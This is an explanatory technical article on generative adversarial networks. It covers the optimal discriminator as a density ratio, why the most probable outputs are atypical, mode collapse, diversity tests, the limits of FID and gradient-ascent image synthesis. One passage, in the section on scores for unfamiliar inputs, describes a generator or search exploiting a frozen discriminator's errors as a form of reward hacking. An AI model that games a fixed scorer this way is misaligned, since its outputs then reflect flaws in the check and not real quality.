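# When the outputs a discriminator rates highest differ from natural samples

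## What a high discriminator score means

In adversarial training, a machine-learning model called the generator learns to produce data, such as photographs, text or robot movements, using scores from a second model, called the discriminator. The discriminator receives real examples mixed with the generator's outputs and estimates the probability that each item is real. It learns from its classification errors, while the generator learns to produce outputs that score higher. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method for images, and a model trained this way is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

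An output can get a higher discriminator score than another while looking less like ordinary real data. This matters whenever someone uses the score to choose or build an output. It happens partly because of the mathematics of a perfect discriminator and partly because real discriminators have defects.

### The game between generator and discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator G takes a string of random numbers z and turns it into an output x = G(z). Because z is random, the outputs follow a probability distribution, whose density at x is q(x). The real data have density p(x). The discriminator D assigns to every x a number between 0 and 1, and the two models pull in opposite directions on one quantity:

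V(D, G) = E_real[log D(x)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(x))]

Here E is the average over real examples in the first term and over generated outputs in the second. V is high when real examples score near 1 and generated ones near 0. Training alternates between a few updates to the discriminator D, which aim to raise V, and one update to the generator G, which aims to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single discriminator update per round in their experiments, which requires the least computation. The generator never receives a real example. Its only information about the data comes through the discriminator, as the direction in which a small change to an output would raise its score.

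Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's poor outputs with near certainty, and log(1 − D) is almost flat there, which leaves the generator little to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended that the generator maximise log D on its outputs instead of minimising log(1 − D). In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) call the original version "minimax" and the replacement "non-saturating", and point out that implementations normally use the replacement. Both versions reward the generator for a higher score on its outputs.

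### The score is a density ratio

Suppose the generator stays as it is and the discriminator becomes as good as possible against it. Writing the averages as an integral gives

V = ∫ [p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx

Nothing in this expression ties the score at one x to the score at another, so the best score can be worked out point by point. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and hence the optimal discriminator:

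D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, calls this a "local density-ratio object". Dividing through by q(x) gives the score as D* = r/(1 + r), where r = p/q is the density ratio, so the ratio can be recovered from the score as r = D*/(1 − D*). *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) explains that the same mapping follows from Bayes' rule, because estimating the ratio is equivalent to estimating the probability that an item is real.

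A score of 0.9 means that an output is nine times as frequent in the data as among the generator's outputs. The score doesn't measure how frequent the output is in the data. An output that appears once in a million real examples and once in a billion generated ones gets a score of 0.999, while an output that makes up a tenth of both sets gets 0.5.

A small example shows how far the two can part. Let the real data be single numbers from the standard bell curve, the normal distribution N(0, 1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let one generator have the right shape and centre but too little spread, N(0, 0.8²), and another too much, N(0, 1.25²). The density ratio is 0.8·exp(0.28x²) for the narrow generator and 1.25·exp(−0.18x²) for the wide one, which gives these optimal scores:

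| Value x | Real draws at least this far from 0 | D* against the narrow generator | D* against the wide generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 32% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The rarest values score highest against the narrow generator. The most common value, 0, scores below one half because the generator produces it even more often than it appears in the data. Only about one real draw in 300 scores above 0.9. The order reverses against the wide generator, and 0 scores highest. The data are the same in both columns, so the value 4 goes from nearly certain to be real to nearly certain to be fake only because the generator changed.

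This is the right training signal. Weber (2023), in *The Score-Difference Flow for Implicit Generative Modeling*, showed that with an optimal discriminator and certain choices of loss, adversarial training moves each generated sample along the slope of the data's log-density minus the slope of the generator's. In the example, this difference is 0.56x for the narrow generator, which pushes samples outward, and −0.36x for the wide one, which pulls them in. Following only the data's slope would pull every sample towards 0 in both cases, making the narrow generator even narrower. The high score at 4 is useful for training a generator that makes too few extreme values, but it is a bad description of what real data look like.

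### Three things called "optimal"

Much confusion about adversarial training comes from using "optimal" for a single output, for a generator and for a state of the whole game.

The *discriminator-optimal output* is the item that a given discriminator scores above all others. Against the wide generator, it is 0. Against the narrow generator, no such output exists, because every step outward raises the score and a search would never end.

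The *best response* is the generator that does best against a frozen discriminator, one that no longer changes. The generator's result is an average over its outputs, and an average can't exceed its largest value. So the best response, where one exists, produces only the highest-scoring output, or several if they tie. If the table's discriminator for the wide generator were frozen, it would reward a model that outputs 0 every time. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too long without updating the discriminator may map many values of z to the same x, an early description of what is now called mode collapse. A co-trained discriminator can react because it keeps learning from the generator's newest outputs. Once the generator produces only 0, q at 0 becomes enormous and the score there drops towards zero.

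At an *equilibrium* neither model can gain by changing alone. Putting D* back into V gives

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p, q)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator can do no better than q = p. Then D* is ½ wherever there are data, for the commonest value and the rarest alike, and the discriminator prefers nothing to anything else. Such a discriminator cannot pick out the most realistic example. It also exerts no pull on the generator: any generator whose outputs stay within the range of the data would score ½ against it. What keeps the generator at q = p is that a departure would give the discriminator something to learn.

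Even at this ideal equilibrium, the score is fixed only where the data or the generator has some density. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined anywhere else, so its score there may be anything, including more than ½.

The proof also assumes models of unlimited capacity, whereas real discriminators are limited in size and can miss a great deal. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) discusses a theoretical result that, with a discriminator of size n, the training objective can be within ε of its optimum even when the generator produces only on the order of n·log n/ε² distinct images. The paper's test for the number of distinct images found this problem in many well-regarded GAN training methods. More recent generators produce far better-looking images, but *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) reports that their training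 images fall outside the set of images they typically generate.

The formula for the equilibrium does not describe how training gets there. Fedus and colleagues placed the data on one line and the generator's initial outputs on a parallel one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives no usable gradient there because the two sets do not overlap, but the non-saturating version of the game still brought the generator onto the data. D* defines what an optimal discriminator's score means against one particular generator. At the end of a real training run, a discriminator still scores some outputs higher than others. If it is a good discriminator, those differences reflect the errors its generator still makes, and a new generator would require different scores.

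### Why the most probable output can be atypical

If the score left out q and gave the data's density p(x) directly, the highest-scoring output would be the most probable one. For data with many dimensions, such as images, that output is usually still nothing like a real example.

A list of 512 independent numbers, each drawn from N(0, 1), is a point in 512-dimensional space. The probability density is highest at the centre, where all the numbers are 0. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of 512 squares, each averaging 1, so it comes out near 512, and the distance is near √512, about 22.6. Nearly all points drawn this way lie between 20.5 and 24.7 units from the centre, and the chance that one falls within 10 units is below one in 10^90.

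Draws land far from the centre, where density is lower, because there is much more volume there. Density falls with distance r in proportion to exp(−r²/2), but the volume at that distance grows in proportion to r^511. Their product peaks close to r = 22.6 and is negligible elsewhere. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the log-density at the centre exceeds that of most draws by an amount proportional to the number of dimensions. Here the excess is about 256, so the density at the centre is about 10^111 times that at a typical draw, yet in practice no draws land there.

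Draws from a distribution turn up in what information theory calls its typical set, the outcomes whose information content, −log p(x), is close to the distribution's average. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrated this with a Gaussian distribution over images, centred on a uniformly grey picture. The grey picture is the most probable image, but no draw resembles it. A point at the right distance from the centre can still be unlike a typical sample, as *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) cautions. For example, a point with one coordinate at 22.6 and the other 511 at zero lies on the shell but does not resemble a draw. A typical sample has many statistics near their expected values at once, as *StressDream* (2026), a paper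 on steering video models, notes for random noise vectors.

Models trained on photographs behave similarly. Nalisnick and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a model trained on small pictures of clothing assigned an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, though nobody had seen the model generate one. Another model, trained on pictures of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images, yet it never generated a house number. The researchers conjectured that typicality explains this. A test based on typicality caught several of the hard cases but failed on others, so the Gaussian account may not be the whole explanation.

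In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched directly for the most probable images under diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise from it step by step. They built a sampler that steers towards high probability density. It produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the steering began. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling in practice never returns images of such high likelihood. The simplest images come out as the most probable, and on a dataset of faces, the model's likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with a measure of how much information the image held.

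The two effects can occur together, as they do when the overly wide generator described earlier has a spread of 1.25 in each of 512 dimensions. With one dimension, the highest score fell on 0, which is also the most common real value, so the discriminator-optimal output looked normal. With 512 dimensions, the maximum is still at the centre, where the density ratio is about e^114, compared with about e^22 for a typical real draw. Both scores round to 1, but a search that follows the ratio upwards leaves the real data and ends at the centre, where no real samples occur.

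### Scores on unfamiliar inputs

The discussion so far applies to a discriminator computed from the exact densities of both distributions. A trained discriminator is a neural network fitted only to samples, and it returns a number for any input, whether or not its training data included anything similar.

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, Santhanam and Grnarova (2018) illustrated the problem by training a classifier to separate two clusters of points in two dimensions, centred on (3, 3) and (−3, −3). The classifier learned a dividing line and gave high probabilities to whole regions on either side of it where it had seen no points. The discriminator of a GAN trained on two such clusters also appeared to give high scores where there were neither real nor generated samples. Training on classification rewards a discriminator for separating the samples it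 sees, but doesn't constrain its scores farther away.

The same paper also contains evidence on the other side. Santhanam and Grnarova took real images from four standard datasets and used five attack methods to add faint perturbations designed to make a classifier mislabel them. The discriminator had not been trained on such perturbations, yet it consistently scored the altered images lower than the originals. So a discriminator can detect some kinds of unfamiliar input. But these attacks targeted a separate classifier and did not try to raise the discriminator's score, whereas a generator is updated to raise that score at every step of its training.

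Density ratios estimated with a classifier can be wrong well before the inputs become wholly unfamiliar. The estimates fail when the two distributions lie far apart, which *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls a density chasm. The paper measures the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over draws from p, in nats. The estimates typically worked well below roughly 20 nats and were often severely inaccurate across larger gaps. In the cases plotted, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. A gap of 20 nats is small in many dimensions: the two faulty generators from the table, repeated over 512 coordinates, lie about 30 nats (narrow) and 22 nats (wide) from the data.

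*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives a simple example of how this happens. Two bell curves of equal width are some distance apart, and their true log-ratio is a straight line with a moderate slope. A classifier of exactly the right form estimates that slope from samples. If no sample from either curve happens to fall on the far side of the midpoint, a steeper line always fits the labels better, so the fitted slope grows without bound. The classifier then labels every sample correctly but gets the ratio very wrong. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a related problem, in which a classifier that separates images from noise can reach very high accuracy without learning anything meaningful about images, after which its weights practically stop changing. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the scores mean what the formula for D* implies.

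The usual remedy is to put a chain of intermediate distributions between the two distributions, so that each classifier makes a harder and more informative comparison. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that this leads to another form of the same problem, because each classifier learns from one pair of neighbouring distributions but must then score inputs from elsewhere. For sequences, such as text or a robot's movements, the density ratio of the whole sequence is the product of the ratios at each step. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mild mismatch at each step makes the variance of this product grow exponentially with length. If one process can reach a state that the other cannot, the ratio does not exist.

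Whether such errors matter depends on whether the discriminator is still being trained. If it is trained alongside the generator, any outputs that get undeservedly high scores become new examples of fakes, and the discriminator can correct itself. A frozen discriminator gets no such examples, so its errors remain, and a generator or search that keeps optimizing the score will tend to find them, which is a form of reward hacking.

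### The contrast with likelihood training

Likelihood training, the method behind next-token prediction in language models, uses no discriminator. The model assigns a probability to each real example, and training raises it. In the common autoregressive form, which Chen sets out, the model predicts each element of a sequence from the real elements before it, and the training objective is the sum of the log-probabilities. The model generates nothing while it learns, whereas an adversarial generator is trained only on how its outputs are scored. The likelihood loss grows without limit as the probability of a real example approaches zero, so a likelihood-trained model has to cover every kind of example in its data, even if it also gives some probability to poor outputs. An adversarial generator is not directly penalised for leaving out kinds of example; omissions affect its training only by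 changing how the discriminator scores the outputs it does produce. Likelihood training also provides a score, the model's probability for an output. Karczewski and colleagues produced their cartoons and blank images by maximising an estimate of this kind of score, although random draws from the same models looked like photographs.

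## Generators that collapse onto the outputs a discriminator rates highest

Real data usually form clusters, called modes, such as the ten digits in handwriting samples or the breeds in dog photographs. A generator suffers mode collapse when it leaves out some of these clusters or reduces a varied cluster to a few near-identical outputs. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, called it probably the most important problem with GANs. Complete collapse, where every random input z leads to the same output, is rare, but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, many generated pictures share the same colours or textures, or show the same dog from several angles.

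### Which model moves first

Goodfellow suggested that mode collapse may come from the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator, which is to repeat the highest-scoring output. He explained how by comparing two versions of the game:

min_G max_D V(D, G)  and  max_D min_G V(D, G)

The min–max version pairs each candidate generator with the discriminator that does best against it, and the generator that scores best under this test is the one that reproduces the data. The max–min version pairs each candidate discriminator with the generator that does best against it. Because the discriminator is fixed, that generator collapses onto the outputs the discriminator rates highest. Actual training alternates small steps on the two models, which solves neither problem. It is intended to approximate min–max, but Goodfellow observed that it often behaves like max–min.

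If the models have unlimited capacity, both versions give the same V. Suppose the discriminator's highest score is M. The generator's best response makes the second term of V equal to log(1 − M), and the first term can't exceed log M, so V is at most log M + log(1 − M). This bound is largest at M = ½, so the discriminator does best by scoring everything ½, which gives V = −log 4, the same as at the equilibrium. But the generator can differ, because with this discriminator V is the same for every generator, whether or not it reproduces the data.

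Many researchers blamed collapse on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original objective minimises. Goodfellow disagreed, because GANs also collapse when they are built to minimise a divergence that heavily penalises omissions. Generators also often drop more modes than minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence would cause them to drop.

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes the same process one update at a time. An ordinary generator update treats the current discriminator as fixed, so each update is a partial collapse towards the single point that the discriminator rates highest. The discriminator then lowers its score at that point, another point becomes the highest rated, and the generator moves there. This cycle can repeat forever.

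### Eight clusters on a ring

Metz and colleagues demonstrated this cycle with two-dimensional data. The real points came from eight narrow Gaussian clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2. A generator that had learned the data would put an eighth of its points in each cluster. The ordinary generator put nearly all of its points in one cluster at a time and moved around the ring as training went on, without ever spreading out across the clusters or settling on one.

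Their remedy, unrolling, updates the generator based partly on how the discriminator would respond. Before each generator update, unrolling simulates K training steps of the discriminator against the current generator. It then scores the generator against the simulated discriminator and calculates how a small change to the generator would alter that score. The first part of this calculation treats the simulated discriminator as fixed, as in ordinary training. The second part accounts for how the K steps would have turned out differently if the generator had changed. If the generator concentrates its output on one point, the simulated discriminator rates that point lower, and the second part includes this penalty in the generator's update. The real discriminator then gets one ordinary update.

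With K = 10, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters and stayed there. Some of the benefit came from scoring the generator with a more up-to-date discriminator, not from the second part of the calculation. On the ring, training became stable at three unrolling steps with or without the second part, probably because the simple discriminator was already close to its optimum. When Metz and colleagues made the discriminator lag by updating the generator five times for each discriminator update, training needed five unrolling steps with the second part and ten without it.

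A harder test used images made of three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 combinations. Metz and colleagues drew 25,600 images from each trained generator, had a separate classifier read the digits, and counted the combinations that appeared at least once:

| Discriminator size relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
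| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

These are averages over runs that varied a lot, and a single unrolling step seems to have made the larger model slightly worse. Unrolling helped most where the discriminator was weakest. Metz and colleagues had to shrink their models to produce these failures, since reasonably sized ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling.

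Collapse is hard to spot by eye. Dropping modes can even make samples look better, because the generator can devote its capacity to the most common kinds of image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, samples from models trained with 0, 1, 5 and 10 unrolling steps looked equally good. Metz and colleagues therefore searched each generator's inputs for the z that best reproduced a given training image. The model without unrolling came closest of the four for only 0.63% of the images, and the ten-step model for 61%. Unrolling requires extra computation, which grows in proportion to the number of steps.

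Metz and colleagues also tried the opposite of anticipation, scoring the generator with five older discriminators. The longer they kept each one before replacing it, the less stable training became, until the generator's points left the plotted area. They suspect the generator was exploiting the outdated discriminators' errors on unfamiliar inputs.

### A face generator trained to look fake

In *Amplifying The Uncanny*, an art project as much as an experiment, Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2020) froze the discriminator of StyleGAN, a GAN that produces nearly photorealistic faces, and continued to train the generator. They also reversed the generator's usual goal, training it to lower the discriminator's score and so to produce whatever the discriminator most confidently classed as fake.

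After 500 updates, the faces were still recognisable, but a red hue covered the skin and spread into the background, and blue patches surrounded the eyes. The eyes no longer lined up, the wrinkles around them had become too sharp, and the hair had a repeating texture. After 2,000 updates, the generator produced effectively the same image for every random input, a crude caricature in flat colours with barely recognisable human features.

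Broad and colleagues describe the procedure as maximising the "unlikelihood" of the data. The formula for the optimal discriminator suggests that it more specifically amplifies the generator's own characteristic mistakes, because the discriminator gives low scores to whatever the generator produces more often than it occurs in the data. These mistakes should be the first features to grow. The pictures are consistent with this, as they show misaligned eyes and repetitive hair, which were already known signs of a GAN-made face. Broad and colleagues suggest that the area around the eyes suffered because generators sometimes produce a face halfway between one with glasses and one without.

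The final caricature looks like neither a photograph nor the nearly lifelike fakes on which the discriminator was trained. The output that a discriminator rates most fake can therefore be as untypical of fakes as its highest-rated output is of real data. Under the best-response argument, a generator rewarded for low scores should end on the single lowest-scoring output, but the project demonstrates this less cleanly. Broad and colleagues attribute the final collapse to a runaway loop in which each update made the discriminator more certain and the next update larger, until the changes had wiped out all fine detail. They relied on their own judgment of the images and took no measurements. The result also depended on when they froze the discriminator. An earlier version of the model gave muddy, washed-out faces, and a later one gave hard, geometric features.

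### How few outputs can satisfy a discriminator

A discriminator that keeps learning should in principle detect missing variety and lower its scores for whatever the generator repeats. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a discriminator's limited size can prevent this.

Take m independent draws from the real data and let a generator do nothing but return one of these m images at random. A discriminator of unlimited capacity could memorise the list and tell the two distributions apart perfectly. Now consider all discriminators that a network with p adjustable parameters can represent. Arora and colleagues showed that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−p), none of them gains more than ε over guessing, provided that

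m ≥ c·p·Δ²·log(L·L_φ·p/ε)/ε²

where c is a constant, Δ bounds the size of the terms in the training objective, and L and L_φ limit how fast the discriminator and the objective can change. The proof rests on the small number of truly different discriminators that p parameters allow. For any one of them, the average score over m random images is close to the average over all real data. With enough images, this holds for all of them at once, so none can tell the short list from the full distribution. Showing the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because its capacity sets the limit.

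The theorem assumes nothing about what the data look like, and its technical conditions are mild. It requires a bounded objective. The logarithm is unbounded, but training programs often use a bounded version. The limits on the rate of change affect the result only logarithmically. The theorem covers discriminators that score one output at a time. A popular remedy, which Goodfellow recommended, lets the discriminator compare each image with others from the same batch to detect outputs that are unusually alike.

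The size of the bound is a more serious limitation. The discriminator of StyleGAN2, a successor to StyleGAN, has about 24 million parameters (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025, *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*). With ε = 0.1, p/ε² comes to 2.4 billion images before the constant and the logarithm, and a generator that produces billions of different faces has not collapsed in the usual sense. The bound is sufficient, and far fewer images may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't give the minimum. It also doesn't show that training leads to such a generator, only that the generator could score well on the training objective.

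Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, questioned whether this loophole matters for actual generators. A neural network fed with continuous random numbers can't easily produce just m isolated images, and a discriminator only needs to detect the fakes that its own generator can make. For several families of generator, they designed discriminators of moderate size that can fail to tell the real and generated distributions apart only if the two are close, in which case the generator can't have dropped many modes. For generators built from invertible networks, one extra layer in the discriminator is enough.

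These guarantees assume that the generator family can reproduce the real data exactly, and Bai and colleagues conclude that an invertible network probably can't do so for real images. Their experiments used synthetic data. They conjecture that collapse in practice comes from incomplete optimisation, and point out that a freshly trained discriminator can often still tell a finished GAN's images from real ones. When it can, at least one discriminator of that size still distinguishes the generator's images from real ones, so Arora's theorem doesn't apply.

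### Counting duplicates

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* estimates how many different images a real generator produces. Nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of pictures, so the paper uses a test based on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

A sample of s images contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs. If the generator has N equally likely outputs, each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the chance of finding no match is about exp(−s²/2N). This chance is one half when s is about 1.18·√N, so if a sample of s images contains a duplicate half the time, N is about 0.72·s², which the paper rounds up to s².

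Generated images are never identical in every pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates. A program selects the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, and a person checks them for duplicates. The researchers applied the test to GANs trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. A sample of 400 images from DCGAN, a standard convolutional design, had an even chance of containing a duplicate, which implies at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. ALI, which also learns to map images back to their random inputs, needed 1,000 images for the same chance, which suggests up to a million faces.

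The team tested each CIFAR-10 class separately, using a GAN that had the best image-quality score at the time. Finding duplicates took samples of 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but only 50 for cars and frogs. The result for cars implies that the GAN could generate about 2,500 distinct ones, fewer than the 6,000 in the dataset. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generator had not simply memorised its data.

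The researchers also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different sizes. The estimated number of faces grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. This matches the form of Arora's bound, though the numbers are far smaller and the researchers called the experiment crude. Arora and colleagues had proposed training a mixture of several generators and discriminators as a remedy. With five of each, the mixture raised DCGAN's quality score on CIFAR-10 from 7.16 to 7.72, but on faces, a mixture of three produced duplicates in samples of 400, just like a single DCGAN.

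The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the birthday calculation assumes all outputs are equally likely. If one image made up 10% of a generator's output, a sample of 20 would probably contain it at least twice, however varied the rest were. Finding duplicates therefore shows that a few images take up too much of the output, which is a form of collapse, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how many different images the generator can make.

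The estimate also depends on what counts as a duplicate. CelebA contains photographs of about 11,000 people, so a random sample of 400 real photographs should contain around seven pairs showing the same person, if each person appears equally often. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced the human inspector with FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and estimated that a generator trained on 20,000 images could produce about 60,000 distinct faces. Because FaceNet tests whether two faces match, this estimate is closer to a count of people than of pictures and isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

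### What FID hides

Researchers usually compare image generators by their Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A network pretrained to classify photographs turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. FID compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ (the spread of the features and their correlations) of the real images, r, with those of the generated ones, g:

FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

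Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower FID is better. FID uses only the mean and covariance of the features, so it can't separate distributions that share both. If there is one feature and it follows the standard bell curve in the real data, a generator that produces only the values −1 and 1, equally often, matches its mean and variance and gets an FID of 0. The standard network produces 2,048 features, and 2,049 well-placed points can match any mean and covariance in that many dimensions. Images with exactly those features may not exist, but FID wouldn't penalise a generator for producing only them.

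Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to some real image in feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to some generated one. A generator that repeats a few excellent images has high precision and low recall. "Close" means inside a ball around an image that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. A generated image far from all the others therefore gets a huge ball, which can inflate recall by taking in many real images. A third measure, coverage, avoids this by drawing the balls around the real images and counting how many contain a generated one.

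Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, showed that recall and coverage can differ widely. They trained small GANs on points spread evenly around a ring. With a common stabilising penalty on the discriminator, recall reached 0.95, but coverage was only 0.37 because most of the generated points crowded into a few narrow arcs.

In Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 3.19 and a coverage of 0.78. A variant that rewards differences between outputs had a slightly better FID, 3.16, but a coverage of only 0.52. The 0.52 may be unreliable, because Lin and colleagues also describe the coverage of all the methods in this comparison as very similar throughout training, which doesn't fit a gap this large.

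Huang and colleagues report another mismatch on the same dataset. StyleGAN-XL, a larger successor, had a better FID than their own model (1.85 against 1.96) but worse recall (0.47 against 0.57). StyleGAN-XL's discriminator contains a network pretrained on ImageNet, the same collection of photographs used to train the network that FID uses. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this overlap can lower FID without making the images look better to people. In such cases the generator has partly learned to produce images that score well on FID.

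### Whether newer losses cure collapse

Huang and colleagues attribute much of mode collapse to the ordinary training objective, which trains the discriminator only to separate real images from generated ones. If a single boundary separates them, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its outputs just across that boundary, in one place. Their model, R3GAN, uses a relativistic loss from 2018 that pairs each generated image G(z) with a real image x and depends on the difference between their scores, D(G(z)) − D(x). Generated images are then scored relative to every real image rather than against one common boundary. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the ordinary objective has a vast number of poor solutions where training can get stuck, and that the relativistic one has none that correspond to dropped modes.

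Huang and colleagues proved that training with the relativistic loss alone doesn't always converge. They added two penalties that keep the discriminator's score from changing too steeply, one around real images and one around generated ones, and proved that training with both converges if it starts close enough to the solution. On the 1,000 digit combinations, a small network with both penalties produced 693 with the ordinary loss and all 1,000 with the relativistic loss. With only the penalty around real images, training broke down under either loss.

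The full R3GAN also covered all 1,000 and produced them in nearly equal proportions, while StyleGAN2 reached 940. On photographs, R3GAN had better recall than earlier GANs and equal or slightly lower recall than diffusion models. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, for example, it scored 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text.

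Counting digit combinations shows whether each one appears, but not how varied its images are. Lin and colleagues looked for collapse within modes, meaning that many values of z produce almost the same output. They trained R3GAN on two simple sets of points and found that its outputs still bunched together. They give only plots for R3GAN, not measurements, and their networks were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about the full-sized model.

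Lin and colleagues' remedy trains an additional network to identify which z produced which output. The generator is also trained to reduce this network's loss, which encourages it to keep outputs from different inputs distinguishable. On the ring, this raised coverage from 0.34 to 0.85. On CIFAR-10, the gain depended on whether training also used randomly altered copies of the images, a common way to stop the discriminator from memorising its examples. Without these copies, StyleGAN2's coverage rose from 0.64 to 0.73, with recall unchanged. With them, coverage was already 0.780 and rose only to 0.784. Lin and colleagues believe that the altered copies hide the underlying defect without removing it, but the same numbers would also fit a simpler explanation, that training with altered copies had left little collapse of this kind to correct.

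## Images found by searching for the highest score, and the dispute over the most face-like face

A program can raise a discriminator's score by starting with a photograph or random noise and changing the pixels directly, without a generator to limit which pictures it can reach. The results often look nothing like real images. In 2022 these results became the subject of a dispute in AI safety about whether face generators are good evidence that machines can learn human values.

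### Gradient ascent on an image

Training a neural network keeps the data fixed and adjusts the network's weights. Gradient ascent on an image keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. If x is the list of pixel values and s(x) the score, each step is

x_new = x + η·∇s(x)

The program computes the score of the current image, then works backwards through the network to get ∇s(x), which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel value increases. It multiplies this list by a small number η, adds the result to the image, and repeats.

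A search of this kind tends to produce noise because it can add up a huge number of tiny gains. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the score is about equally sensitive to each of them, and every number changes by the same barely visible amount. If every change is in the direction that raises the score, the total effect is typically about √150,528, or 388, times larger than if the directions were random, because random changes mostly cancel out. So a pattern that looks like faint random noise to a person can move the score much further than real random noise would, without depicting any object.

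DeepDream, which Alexander Mordvintsev published in 2015, made gradient ascent on images widely known. It used Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. The user picks one of the network's internal layers. The search then changes the image to increase that layer's overall response, which strengthens any pattern the layer already detects faintly. The search also works on several smaller copies of the image, called octaves, so it changes both large shapes and fine texture. Feeding each result back in, slightly enlarged, produces a video that zooms endlessly into new patterns.

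### Dreaming with a discriminator

In *Discriminator Synthesis*, Porres (2021) replaced DeepDream's classifier with StyleGAN2 discriminators, which researchers usually discard after training. The training data included portraits, paintings, scenes from the video game Minecraft, and images of cars, cats, churches and Central American textiles.

A StyleGAN2 discriminator is a chain of blocks that each halve the resolution, so eight blocks reduce an image 1,024 pixels wide to a 4 × 4 grid of features. The final stage has four layers: one that compares the images in a batch, one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, the last of which outputs the realness score. Porres could amplify any of these layers, alone or in combination. In one example, the search started from random noise and took 20 steps, with ten octaves (image sizes), each smaller than the last by a factor of 1.4, so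 the smallest was about 50 pixels wide.

The discriminator's repeated halving caused size errors on the smaller octaves, so Porres enlarged each one back to full resolution. This made the program about twice as slow. Without the enlargement, the images came out fuzzy and were sometimes completely different, so how the images are resized affects what such a search finds.

The blocks that handle the finest detail generally gave nothing meaningful, and the final fully connected layers added little of interest. Two of the discriminators, one for satellite landscapes and one for the work of the artist Frea Buckler, had started out as face discriminators and received only limited further training. Their high-resolution layers gave similar results, which Porres attributes to this shared origin. A dreamed image can therefore contain leftovers from earlier training that are unrelated to the data the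 discriminator was last trained on.

None of these pictures is the image that a discriminator rates most real. The last layer counts some of the features it receives as evidence of a real image and others as evidence of a fake, so strengthening a layer's response can lower the score as easily as raise it. Even at the output layer, a search that only increases the size of the response can lower the score, because a large negative output means "fake". Porres intended the method for artists, judged the results by eye and did not report how real the discriminator rated them.

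Searching for the highest final score would also be complicated in StyleGAN2, because its discriminator has a layer that compares the images in a batch. With a single image, this layer measures no variation, just as it would with a batch of identical copies. The discriminator would then be scoring the image under conditions that didn't occur in training.

### Searching at many resolutions at once

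*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) showed that gradient ascent can also produce recognisable scenes. It used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image I into a list of 512 numbers, f(I), and a text into another such list, u. The search raises the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is highest when they point in the same direction. The similarity measures how well the image fits the text, not whether the image is real.

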